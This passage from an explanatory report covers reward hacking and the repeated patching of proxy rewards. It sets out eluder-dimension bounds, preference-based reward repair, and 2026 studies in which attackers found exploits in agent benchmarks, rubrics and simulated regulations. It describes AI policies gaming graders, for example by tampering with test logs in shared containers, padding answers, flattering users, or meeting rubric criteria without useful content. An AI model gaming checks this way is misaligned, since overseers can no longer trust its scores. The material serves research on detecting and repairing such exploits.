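Developers can do much better by choosing the tests themselves. If any task is allowed, each one can check every state's reward against a threshold at the same time, halving the range of possible values for each reward. Ten tasks are then enough to locate rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.001, however many states there are.

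### The longest run of surprises

*Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) defines a more general count that covers rewards that are not linear. The paper illustrates it with a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but must tell them something new each time. The eluder dimension is how long she can keep this up, which corresponds to the longest run of surprises a learner can face.

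The eluder dimension is a property of a set of reward functions, any of which might be the true one. A reply is ε-independent of earlier replies if two functions in the set differ by more than ε on it, but their squared differences on the earlier replies add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every reply is independent of those before it, using a single tolerance of ε or more throughout. With linear rewards and zero tolerance, independence is ordinary linear independence, and the dimension is d.

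With a positive tolerance, the dimension for linear rewards is at most of order d log(1/ε). The logarithm appears because a mild case gives little information about an extreme one. Suppose only length matters, and a thousand extra words change the reward by somewhere between −1 and 1. If ε is 0.01, the first two surprises can be replies just over five words too long, and each later surprise can have about 1.4 times as many extra words as the one before. There can be 17 such replies before the extra length passes a thousand words. So after developers patch a mild exploit of one feature, a stronger exploit of the same feature can still appear.

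Learning from comparisons adds little to the count for linear rewards. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that the constant comparisons leave undetermined only raises d to d + 1 in the bound. The bound is larger for curved rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) cites one of order d² log(1/ε) for quadratic functions, which have a separate coefficient for every pair of features.

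The count can also be very large for a simple set of functions. Russo and Van Roy describe n actions, exactly one of which earns a reward of 1. Each failed try rules out only that action, so they put the eluder dimension at n. Strictly it is n − 1, because the last action's reward is already known once the others have failed, and *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives n − 1 as the limit for any set of n functions. A model that predicts 0 for every action is wrong about only one of them. So a reward model can be 99.9% accurate on randomly chosen replies and still be open to hundreds of successive surprises.

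A neural network can produce this pattern with one unit. Suppose a reply has 20 features, each equal to 1 or −1, and the reward is a ReLU unit with output max(0, w·φ − 18). If w matches one combination of features, the unit outputs 2 for that combination and 0 for all others. There are 2²⁰ combinations, so the learner may face about a million surprises, while a linear reward with exact values would allow 20. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) notes that the eluder dimension never exceeds the number of possible inputs. For a language model's replies, that limit is too large to be useful.

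The eluder dimension limits failures only for a learner that explores in the right way. The learner in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen, 2013) scores each action at the highest value that still fits the evidence, then takes the top-scoring action. If that action turns out as good as its score, nothing better exists, because no action's true value exceeds its score. If it turns out worse, the result contradicts the learner's estimate. Wen proves that when the environment is deterministic and the true value function is among those the learner considers, the number of episodes in which it acts suboptimally is at most the eluder dimension. An ordinary reward model may underrate the best reply, in which case the policy never tries it and nobody discovers the error.

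### Repairing a proxy with preferences

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates patching with a procedure called preference-based reward repair. The procedure represents the true reward as the proxy plus a correction g, which starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the corrected proxy, gathers episodes from that policy and from a fixed reference policy, and collects judgments of which episode in each pair is better. It then refits g, a neural network, to all the comparisons so far.

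If the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the comparison doesn't show whether the winner's score is too low or the loser's too high. The procedure penalises changes to the winner's score, so it favours lowering the loser's. It also penalises corrections to pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

A constructed example shows when this works best. Of n options, the proxy ranks a bad one first and the best one second, and the reference policy picks something better than the bad one. One comparison lowers the bad option's score, and the policy switches to the best option. If the pairs were chosen at random, it would take n/2 comparisons on average to include the bad option. In a second example, the proxy underrates the best option. The repaired policy beats the reference policy, so the comparisons agree with the proxy, and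 repair stops before the policy reaches the best option.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and tomato watering. The true reward, rather than human judges, generated the preferences. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. After two rounds, repair was well ahead of every alternative except in traffic, where it matched a method that learns the reward from scratch. In the other three simulations, it had a statistically significant lead over every alternative in at least one round, with nine random seeds. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual one.

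Most of these proxies have one main flaw, such as a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered, so a quick repair is unsurprising. No one has tested how the number of repair rounds grows with the number of independent flaws. On the tomato task, repair failed to reach near-optimal behaviour when the starting proxy was a random network.

The method has two guarantees, each for a different version. The first is that cumulative regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best one, grows at most in proportion to √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the true reward of an episode is linear in known features, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the features and weights have known bounds. This guarantee also requires extra exploration. When comparing the current policy with the reference policy would reveal too little,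 the program instead compares the two plausible policies whose difference is most uncertain.

This bound doesn't imply that patching ends. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round drops tenfold, but the total shortfall, or regret, can still rise tenfold. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three small random problems for 50,000 rounds and found that regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half. They had to use a narrower confidence range than the theorem calls for, because a range that is too wide never rules out any policy.

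The four main simulations leave out the extra exploration, so the regret bound does not apply to them. For this simpler version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but they do not prove that it stops changing. The proof assumes error-free preferences over all pairs of episodes that the two policies can produce, and a corrected proxy that fits all of those preferences.

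### A missing feature

All the finite counts assume that the proxy can represent the true reward. Suppose a genuine citation is worth 1 and an invented one −2, but the proxy's only feature is the number of citations. With one feature, the linear bound allows one exploit.

The proxy starts with a weight of 1 per citation. The policy invents five citations, which raises the proxy by 5 and lowers the true reward by 10. Developers change the weight to −2, and the policy stops citing anything. People then point out that a reply with five genuine citations is worth 5, which requires a weight of 1 again. No number of patches to the weight is enough, because any single weight scores invented and genuine citations the same.

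Adding a feature for genuine citations solves this, and two exact values then settle both weights, but it also raises the limit from one exploit to two. If the policy next cites genuine sources that don't support its claims, developers need a third feature. As long as each exploit exposes an unlisted feature, d grows as fast as the number of exploits, so the bound never limits that number. The curvature version fails the same way because the Hessian has no row for an omitted coordinate.

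A proxy that omits a term is easier to fix if the model can still compute the term from its inputs. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, but the correction network took the state of the simulation and the policy's actions as inputs, so it could learn the cost from comparisons.

### Wrong feedback and faulty patches

A small error in judging one exploit can cause a large error in a linear proxy's weights. Suppose one exploit has features (1, 0) and another has (1, 0.1). The second weight is ten times the difference between their true rewards, so an error of 0.1 in judging either reward shifts the estimate of that weight by 1. The policy can exploit this error even after the developers have patched both exploits, although two features allow only two linearly independent exploits.

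Random errors mean that developers must see similar exploits repeatedly. Russo and Van Roy bound the number of times a learner can choose an action whose value is uncertain by more than ε. The bound is the eluder dimension multiplied by

4β/ε² + 1

where β is the squared error that the learner allows for noise. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the multiplier is 401. In the tomato simulation, slightly noisier preferences did not affect repair, but doubling the noise parameter made it worse. That doubling turns a comparison that people get right 90% of the time into one they get right 75% of the time.

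As with preference data, repeating the review doesn't correct a bias that reviewers share. Amin and colleagues argue that behaviour the human fails to recognise as suboptimal should not count as a mistake. Under that definition their bound holds, but it limits the number of times the human objects rather than the number of exploits.

A patch can also create an exploit. If a proxy gives 0.5 per hundred extra words and a developer deducts 1 per hundred, the policy gains by leaving out useful material. The linear bound avoids this only because developers refit all the weights to all the earlier evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the penalties on the correction. On the tomato task, the repaired proxy then overrated whatever the reference policy did, so the new policy copied the reference policy and ignored the other tomatoes. In the insulin simulation,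 even the full method produced a proxy that failed when training ran much longer than it had in the repair rounds.

### When the peak or the available actions change

The curvature count assumes that the policy stays at the same peak. Suppose a judge checks only the figures that a reply puts in tables. Let t be the share of the reply's figures that are in tables and y the error in the reply's figures, and let the proxy be −t²y². At a policy with t = 1 and y = 0, the proxy has curvature −2 along y and 0 along t, so t is the one flat direction.

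Suppose a developer who dislikes tables subtracts t² from the reward. The policy moves to t = 0, where the curvature along t is −2 and the curvature along y is zero. The patch has removed the flat direction along t but exposed one along y, and the judge no longer detects wrong figures. A penalty of (t − 1)² would have kept the policy at the old peak and removed the flat direction without exposing another. Most patches are meant to change what the policy does, so they are more like the first penalty.

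A change in the available actions can also break the learning bound. As Amin and colleagues point out, corrections, like comparisons, can't reveal the weight of a feature that is the same for every available action. A wrong weight on opening forbidden files does no harm while a language model has no access to files, but it can become an exploit once the model gets access. This exploit appears late but stays within the original limit if the feature was already among the d that developers measure, whereas the limit rises if a new tool allows behaviour that the features don't describe.

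## What happens when exploits are patched

In 2026, four research teams attacked a reward, patched the weaknesses they found and attacked again. In some of their runs the attacker soon found nothing more, while in others it found a new exploit after nearly every patch.

### Ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a terminal or a web browser. A benchmark's grader serves as the proxy reward, and an exploit is a way to get full marks without doing the task. The paper presents BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, list the weaknesses, and then write an exploit and improve it until it works on as many tasks as possible. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information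 and actions that a model would have in a normal run.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. A second coding agent then used each exploit and the list of flaws to patch the benchmark. The original exploits almost never worked on the patched benchmarks. But when BenchJack ran a new attack on them, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten.

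| Benchmark | Type of task | Hackable after first patch | Weakness behind the new exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web browsing | 6% | Loose matching of short answers |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 8% | Credit for declaring a task impossible |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 15% | Some checks run in the agent's container |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 23% | Grader trusts test logs the agent can influence |
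| NetArena | Computer networks | 69% | Agent's code runs inside the grader |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 80% | Grader trusts test logs the agent can influence |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | Agent and grader share a container |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal use | 95% | Agent and grader share a container |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 99% | Answers recoverable from public data |
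| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 100% | Agent and grader share a container |

The low figures for WebArena and OSWorld are minimums, since each counts only one type of exploit.

Wang and colleagues then put the top four benchmarks in the table through three rounds of patching. The share of hackable tasks fell with each round. By the end, BenchJack could no longer find a working exploit for WebArena or OSWorld, and fewer than 10% of tasks were still hackable on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. The first patch had worked best on these four benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show what three rounds would do for the other six.

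A patch that lowers the hack rate can also prevent honest agents from passing. One of the first patches to OSWorld gives a score of zero on any task whose reference answer comes from the agent's own machine. This stops the agent from tampering with both sides of the comparison, but an honest agent can't pass those tasks either.

### Isolation and fixed rules

According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a patch holds is whether the data the grader reads come from a process or container separate from the agent's. An agent with full control of the grader's container can change the grader's files, programs or output, so rewriting the grading rules there achieves little. Similarly, no weight on the number of citations could separate real citations from invented ones.

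SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro make a useful comparison because both run tests on an agent's repairs to real software. The patch to Pro gave the grader a read-only copy of the agent's work, a separate place for output and no network connection. After the first patch, 23% of Pro's tasks were hackable, compared with 80% of Verified's.

The 23% success rate comes entirely from projects written in Python, where the new exploits succeeded on 171 of 266 tasks, or 64%. They succeeded on none of the other 465 tasks. The patch had closed one known route in another language, but the new exploits also depended on how Python projects run their tests, so the failures on other languages are partly due to what BenchJack had built.

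Isolation wasn't enough to secure MLE-bench. Its patch moved the private answers out of the agent's container, but 74 of 75 tasks stayed hackable because the agent could work out the answers from public copies of the data. The explanation also came after the results, and it doesn't divide the benchmarks cleanly, since Wang and colleagues list OSWorld both among the benchmarks with a separate grader and among those without one.

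They also recommend deterministic scoring, in which a fixed rule always gives the same reply the same score, so an agent can't win points by persuading a language model that acts as judge. But the ten benchmarks don't show that deterministic scoring determines whether patching ends. FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench run fixed tests and stayed almost completely hackable, while WebArena uses a language model to judge some answers and reached zero hackability. A fixed rule does make patches easier to check, because one run shows whether an old exploit still works, while a judge whose scores vary needs many runs.

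### Patches to the symptom

Several of the patches that failed were based on what the last exploit looked like. On SkillsBench, the patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the next exploit used larger ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the patch rejected changes to a list of file names, and the next exploit used a name that wasn't on the list. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, which the agent should report as impossible. The patch gave credit for this report only after some other activity, and the next exploit added activity that did nothing.

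Other patches removed a capability that exploits needed. Some graders had been running the agent's text as program code. On four of the benchmarks, the patches replaced this with strict parsing or a short list of permitted operations. BenchJack did not regain that capability and had to look for a different weakness.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested patches to symptoms for much longer. They wrote 72 simulated sets of regulations, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes regulators later closed. A policy with 30 billion parameters reads the rules and proposes a strategy in plain language. Another language model, the simulator, works out which actions the strategy involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the program writes a patch in plain language and adds it to the rules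 that the policy sees.

A strategy that violates a patch earns no reward. Any other strategy earns 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the strategies proposed in the same round. The policy therefore always has an incentive to look for something better than its last exploit.

In ten-round runs, the policy's strategies matched 61% of the amendments regulators had made to the real rules. Liu and colleagues then extended five of the runs to 100 rounds.

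| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Strategies passing in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that patching does not converge, because the number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 rounds. Under the rules for drug patents and credit cards, the policy kept the same exploit and changed its description to fit the wording of the patches. Scores mostly peaked early, so the later loopholes tended to be worth less.

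The last column makes the conclusion less certain. If passing means obeying every patch, then in four runs no exploit passed in the final round. The policy may have run out of loopholes, or it may have become unable to write any strategy, honest or not, that satisfied dozens of patches at once. One round is also a small sample. The shorter runs had six strategies per round, so 17% is a single strategy.

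The patches change the rules that the policy reads but leave the simulator and the scoring unchanged, so an exploit still earns full points whenever a strategy gets past the wording. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function, but their runs don't test such a patch. Their closest test multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20, which delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many of the historical loopholes the policy found.

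The run on drug patents resembles the history of the real rules, which have also needed one patch after another for more than twenty years. US law once let makers of brand-name drugs stack several 30-month delays on a cheaper competitor. The run's first patch closed this loophole, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches restricted payments to competitors who agree to delay, and the Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches resemble bills that Congress had not passed by 2026.

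### Rubrics and free text

Regulations at least have a simulator with fixed dynamics. The reward for a free-text answer to a medical question usually comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets. The bounds based on counting features help little here, because a judge reading free text has no fixed list of features.

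In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks and rubrics written by a language model. They found that nearly 99% of the untreated rubrics were hackable. Many of the criteria gave credit for mentioning a topic, so an answer could earn the points without containing anything useful.

The test compares two answers. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The adversary wins unless the honest answer scores at least 0.2 higher, on a scale where 1 is full marks. If the adversary wins, a repair step proposes new criteria and keeps those that favour the honest answer over the useless one. The adversary then attacks the new rubric. There are at most two rounds of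 repair.

In one task, an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat needs advice on blood thinners. The original rubric gave credit for naming the usual stroke-risk score, even though the answer using the exploit miscalculated it and recommended a reduced dose without justification. The repaired rubric checks both the calculation and the justification for the dose, and the reward for the policy's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

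The best-documented run trained a model with 9 billion parameters. During training, the adversary attacked 293 rubrics that had just received their first patch and found a new exploit in 247 of them, or 84%. The patches did work against the exploits that prompted them. The average exploit scored 0.40 above the honest answer, and each new criterion cut that lead by 0.23 on average. With about 2.7 criteria per exploit, the total cut would be about 0.62 if their effects add up, putting the honest answer ahead by just over the required 0.2. As with BenchJack, patching usually closed one exploit, and the adversary then found another elsewhere. The run was limited to two rounds, so we can't tell from it whether a tenth attack would fail more often than the second.

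Dai and colleagues also repaired 2,796 tasks before the policy trained on them. The adversary's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01 over the rewrites of each task, but a deliberately useless answer still scored about as well as an honest one. The honest answer scored higher on 33% of the repaired tasks, but it led by the required 0.2 on only 22%, so the other 78% were still hackable by the adversary's own test.

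Part of the drop comes from the way the program chose rewrites. It adopted one only if a fresh attack produced a smaller lead than the previous attack, but leads can vary between attacks on the same rubric. If they varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, this rule would produce an apparent drop of about 0.23 from rewrites that changed nothing. The lead fell by an average of 0.37 with the adopted rewrites, so some of the improvement is probably real. Attacking each adopted rewrite once more, without using the result to decide which to keep, would give a fairer measure of the improvement.

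The type of repair may explain why exploits came back so often. In the 9-billion-parameter run, 81% of the new criteria added points for something that the honest answer contained and the useless one lacked. Adding points for a correct statement does not penalise wrong statements in the same answer. When Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 exploits from all their training runs, a third contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised. Another 29% relied on loosely worded criteria, which a more specific criterion can fix.

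They also patched the instructions for writing rubrics. A language model kept a memo of known exploits and rewrote it seventeen times as new ones appeared. The final version forbids criteria that an answer can meet just by naming a topic, and requires specific claims that a judge can check. Changing the instructions can affect every later rubric, whereas adding a criterion affects only one task.

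Patching the exploits helped even though the repair was incomplete. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the adversary scored 0.533. A version trained without the adversary, but whose tasks and rubrics were also revised during training, scored 0.506.

### Training a detector against the attacker

A patch normally responds to an exploit that has already succeeded. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train an attacker and a detector together, against a reward model that stays fixed. The attacker is a language model that maximises

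proxy reward + λ · log A − KL penalty

where A is the detector's estimate of the probability that a reply is genuine and λ sets how much avoiding detection matters. If A is 0.9, its logarithm is about −0.1, and if A is 0.1, it is about −2.3. The attacker therefore does best with replies that score highly and also look genuine.

The detector is a small network that reads the reward model's internal features. It learns from genuine replies, which are ones that people preferred, and from exploits, which are attacker replies that score higher than the preferred reply, especially if they do so by changing the features in an unusual direction. After a warm-up period, the detector updates only when it fails to catch the attacker's replies. It also keeps training on old exploits that were hard to detect, because a policy can return to a loophole it had abandoned, as Wu and Tang saw with rewritten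 tests.

Beigi and colleagues then freeze the detector and train an ordinary policy on

proxy reward · A^γ

With γ = 2, a proxy reward of 10 falls to 8.1 if A is 0.9 and to 0.4 if A is 0.2. This method was compared with retraining the reward model once on the attacker's replies. The results below are for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained once | Detector |
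|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programming tasks gamed | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The detector did better on all three measures, and two other policies with 7 billion parameters gave similar results. But the detector only reduced the exploits, since the policy still gamed nearly five times as many programming tasks as it had before training.

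Beigi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the detector acts throughout training. But a frozen detector is also a one-time fix, because multiplying the proxy reward by A^γ gives a new proxy that stays the same while the policy learns. Both methods also use replies from the same contest between attacker and detector. The comparison therefore shows the value of a separate detector, but not how much of that value comes from training it together with the attacker.

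Joint training changes which exploits the detector learns from. An attacker that ignores detection has no reason to disguise what it does, so a detector trained on its replies might learn only the obvious signs. When the attacker also has to avoid detection, earlier versions of the detector would have missed its later replies. In this respect, joint training fits many rounds of patching into one training run.

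### When an attacker finds nothing

The claim that no exploit remains in OSWorld and WebArena depends on BenchJack, which used the same coding agent, Claude Code, to attack the benchmarks and to patch them. An exploit that Claude Code tends to overlook may therefore have escaped both steps. Wang and colleagues note that BenchJack's results depend on the ability of the agent behind it, and that it shows which exploits are possible, not that models find them in normal use.

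If 100 independent attacks all fail, a success rate of 3% per attack is still plausible, since 100 failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time. A training run can make far more than 100 attempts, so it could still find an exploit that those attacks missed.

In June 2026, an audit of environments for training models to write code found 11 of 49 tasks hackable. The auditors then repeated it with a newer attacker. Repeating an audit makes sense because the count depends on the attacker as well as the tasks. The other 38 tasks had withstood the first attacks, but a stronger attacker could still break some of them.

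Comparing what two attackers find also gives a rough estimate of how many exploits both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 kinds of exploit, the other finds 15, and 10 kinds are on both lists. The second attacker found half of the first one's kinds. If the two search independently, the second has found about half of all kinds, so its 15 suggest a total of about 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain. But if the attackers have similar training, they will tend to find the same exploits and miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

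Developers can also test a defence on kinds of exploit that they kept out of its design, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has done with 13 kinds. Beigi and colleagues measured how often their detector rated a genuine reply above an exploit of a kind it had not trained on, where 50% is chance. A detector trained on either sycophancy or padding scored 75% to 77% on the other. Scores were only 55% to 62% when either the training or the test involved gamed programming tasks.

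A detector trained on sycophancy cut the share of gamed programming tasks from 61% to 48%, while one trained on gaming itself cut it to 20%. A defence can therefore work well on unfamiliar exploits that resemble the known ones and fail on others. Tests on held-out exploits also cover only exploits that somebody has already thought of.

### Estimating how many kinds remain

Ecologists face a similar problem when they use a sample of animals to estimate how many species live in a forest. Suppose developers collect 200 exploits from a policy and sort them into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds appear once, six appear twice and the other twelve appear more often.

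The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next exploit will be of a new kind. If we remove one of the 200 exploits at random, its kind will be missing from the other 199 only if it belongs to one of the 12 kinds seen once. The probability of that is 12/200, or 6%. The next exploit will be compared with 200 earlier ones instead of 199, so its chance of being new is also about 6%. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 11%.

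A related method, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds. If f₁ kinds appear once and f₂ appear twice, then

unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

Here that gives 144/12 = 12, so there are at least about 42 kinds in total. To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are N rare kinds, each of which turns up m times on average in a sample of this size. The expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then

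N·e^(−m), N·m·e^(−m) and ½N·m²·e^(−m)

Squaring the expected number of kinds seen once and dividing by double the expected number seen twice gives N·e^(−m), the expected number of unseen kinds. If some kinds are rarer than others, the number of unseen kinds tends to be larger than this formula gives, so Chao1 is a lower bound.

Both estimates depend on how people sort the exploits into kinds. Suppose a second person sorts the same exploits and decides that the 12 kinds seen once are six kinds seen twice each. That leaves 24 kinds, none seen only once, so the estimated chance of a new kind falls from 6% to zero, and Chao1 predicts no unseen kinds.

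The methods also assume that each exploit is a random draw from the same source, and an optimiser breaks this assumption. Near the end of ordinary training, all 200 exploits might be of the most rewarding kind, and the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero even if the policy had never tried anything else.

An attacker that seeks new exploits causes the opposite error. If it finds 30 exploits of 30 different kinds, the Good–Turing estimate gives a 100% chance that the next will be new, and the Chao1 formula divides by zero. The simulated regulations have this problem because each patch forbids the policy from repeating a loophole. A list of 64 different loopholes with few repeats is therefore very weak evidence of how many are left.

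Training after a patch also changes how often the remaining exploits appear. Suppose 10% of a policy's replies are exploits, and developers patch all 30 known kinds. If unseen kinds make up 6% of the exploits, they are 0.6% of all replies. If each earns 3 more reward than an ordinary reply, fully optimising the policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 multiplies their odds by e⁶, or about 400. They would then make up about 71% of replies. The 6% therefore describes the policy before the next round of training, which can make a small remainder of exploits the policy's main behaviour.

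Developers can avoid some of these problems by sampling from a fixed policy before patching any exploits and without rewarding novelty. The resulting estimates apply to that policy on the prompts used, so they can't cover an exploit that only a more capable policy could carry out.

Another approach is to estimate how likely a policy is to use a known exploit before it has ever done so. Importance sampling does this by drawing replies from a second policy that exploits often. Each exploit in the sample then counts in proportion to

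probability under the original policy ÷ probability under the second policy

The average of these weights, counting replies without an exploit as zero, is correct over many repetitions. EleutherAI tried importance sampling on reward hacking, but its estimates were too low.

Suppose, for example, that an exploit can take two forms. The original policy produces the first with probability one in 100 million and the second with probability one in a million. The second policy has learned mainly the first form, producing it 99.9% of the time and the second form 0.1% of the time. A sample of 100 replies from the second policy then has a 90% chance of containing only the first form, which gives an estimate of about one in 100 million, roughly a hundred times too low. Otherwise, the sample usually contains one reply of the second form, which makes the estimate about ten times too high.

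The average over all samples is still correct, but a developer with one sample will probably see the low figure. Drawing more replies helps only if the sample is large enough to include the rare form. Using several policies that exploit in different ways is better, though they cannot reveal a form that none of them produces.
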